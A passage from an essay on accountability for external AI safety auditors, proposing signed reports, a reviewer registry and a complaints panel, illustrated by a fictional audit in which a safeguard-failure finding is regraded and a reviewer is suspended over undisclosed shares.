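Reviewers also can't build a track record with ordinary group signatures, because readers can't tell whether the same member signed two findings. Linkable versions solve this, but *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) notes that opening one signature then reveals who made all the linked ones. If the registry identified Halyard over one bad report, it would also reveal who wrote the other nine.

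A signature also cannot show that the person holding the key did the work or did it well. It hides only the signer's name, so if the group has only one chemist, readers will still guess who wrote the chemistry finding.

### One finding from contract to sanction

The following rule makes the lead reviewer's name public, keeps the other reviewers' identities sealed and sets up a complaints procedure. Northfield and the developer agree to it in their engagement letter, the contract for the audit.

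| Clause in the letter | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Northfield registers its tests, its criteria for failure and the form of signature before testing starts | Brundage and colleagues for the tests and criteria; the signature is an addition |
| Northfield's director signs as lead, whatever the result | The Illinois law, and Brundage and colleagues' footnote |
| A registry holds the names, roles and interests of the whole team | Hypothetical |
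| The developer may ask Northfield to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Northfield may explain the effect | Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them |
| The developer's objections go on record, in the report where appropriate | Brundage and colleagues |
| The developer may not punish reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions | AI Evaluator Forum's letter |
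| The developer takes complaints to the registry's panel before any court | Brundage and colleagues for arbitration; the panel is hypothetical |
| The panel may suspend a reviewer, but publishes the name only after deliberate deception | Hypothetical, based on the sanctions Brundage and colleagues propose |

The parties sign the letter on 1 March. Ruth Calder, Northfield's fictional director, registers herself and five colleagues. Marsh declares her doctorate and her old job at a competitor but leaves the question about shares blank.

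On 20 March, Northfield sends the developer a draft with the sentence "The safeguard fails on 12 of 40 requests." The developer asks Northfield to remove two details of how the safeguard works. Northfield agrees and adds that the removals don't affect its conclusion. The developer also argues in a written reply that some of the 12 answers were harmless textbook material.

The report appears on 10 April with Calder's signature, the developer's reply, Okafor's dissent and five file numbers. A conflict statement lists one reviewer's former job with a competitor.

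Two weeks later, the developer complains that Marsh graded the answers wrongly. It also says it suspects that she still owns shares in her former employer, which pays its staff partly in shares. The panel treats these as separate matters, because the first is about the finding and the second is about the reviewer's conduct.

To check the grading, the panel has another microbiologist mark all 40 answers without seeing Marsh's marks. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeat audits like this, with equivalent access, as a way to inspect auditors' work. The second grader counts ten failures. If the safeguard refused 95% of such requests, ten or more failures would occur in about one in 50,000 tests, so the finding stands and Northfield corrects the number.

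The complaint about shares meets one of the grounds for opening a file, so the panel opens file 414 and asks Marsh for her records, which show shares worth $30,000. She says she forgot about them. The panel concludes that she was careless but didn't intend to deceive, and suspends her from registered audits for six months. Northfield must amend its conflict statement. The panel publicly reprimands Calder because she knew that Marsh had worked for a competitor and still let her write and grade the test alone.

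Marsh's name stays sealed, but readers might still work out who she is. If Northfield's website lists only one microbiologist, a notice that "the reviewer who graded the pathogen test" owned shares in a competitor identifies her. The registry could write "a member of the team" instead, but then readers wouldn't know which finding the shares might have influenced.

If Marsh had reported no failures, the developer would have had no reason to complain, even if her grading had been careless. If only developers can complain, the procedure will mostly punish critics, so it must also accept complaints from customers, officials and other evaluators.

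The letter also doesn't oblige the developer to hire Northfield again. A stricter version could require a developer that drops an evaluator within a year of a critical report to explain why to the registry in writing. The developer would probably cite cost or scheduling, and the panel would have trouble proving otherwise unless critical evaluators kept being dropped.
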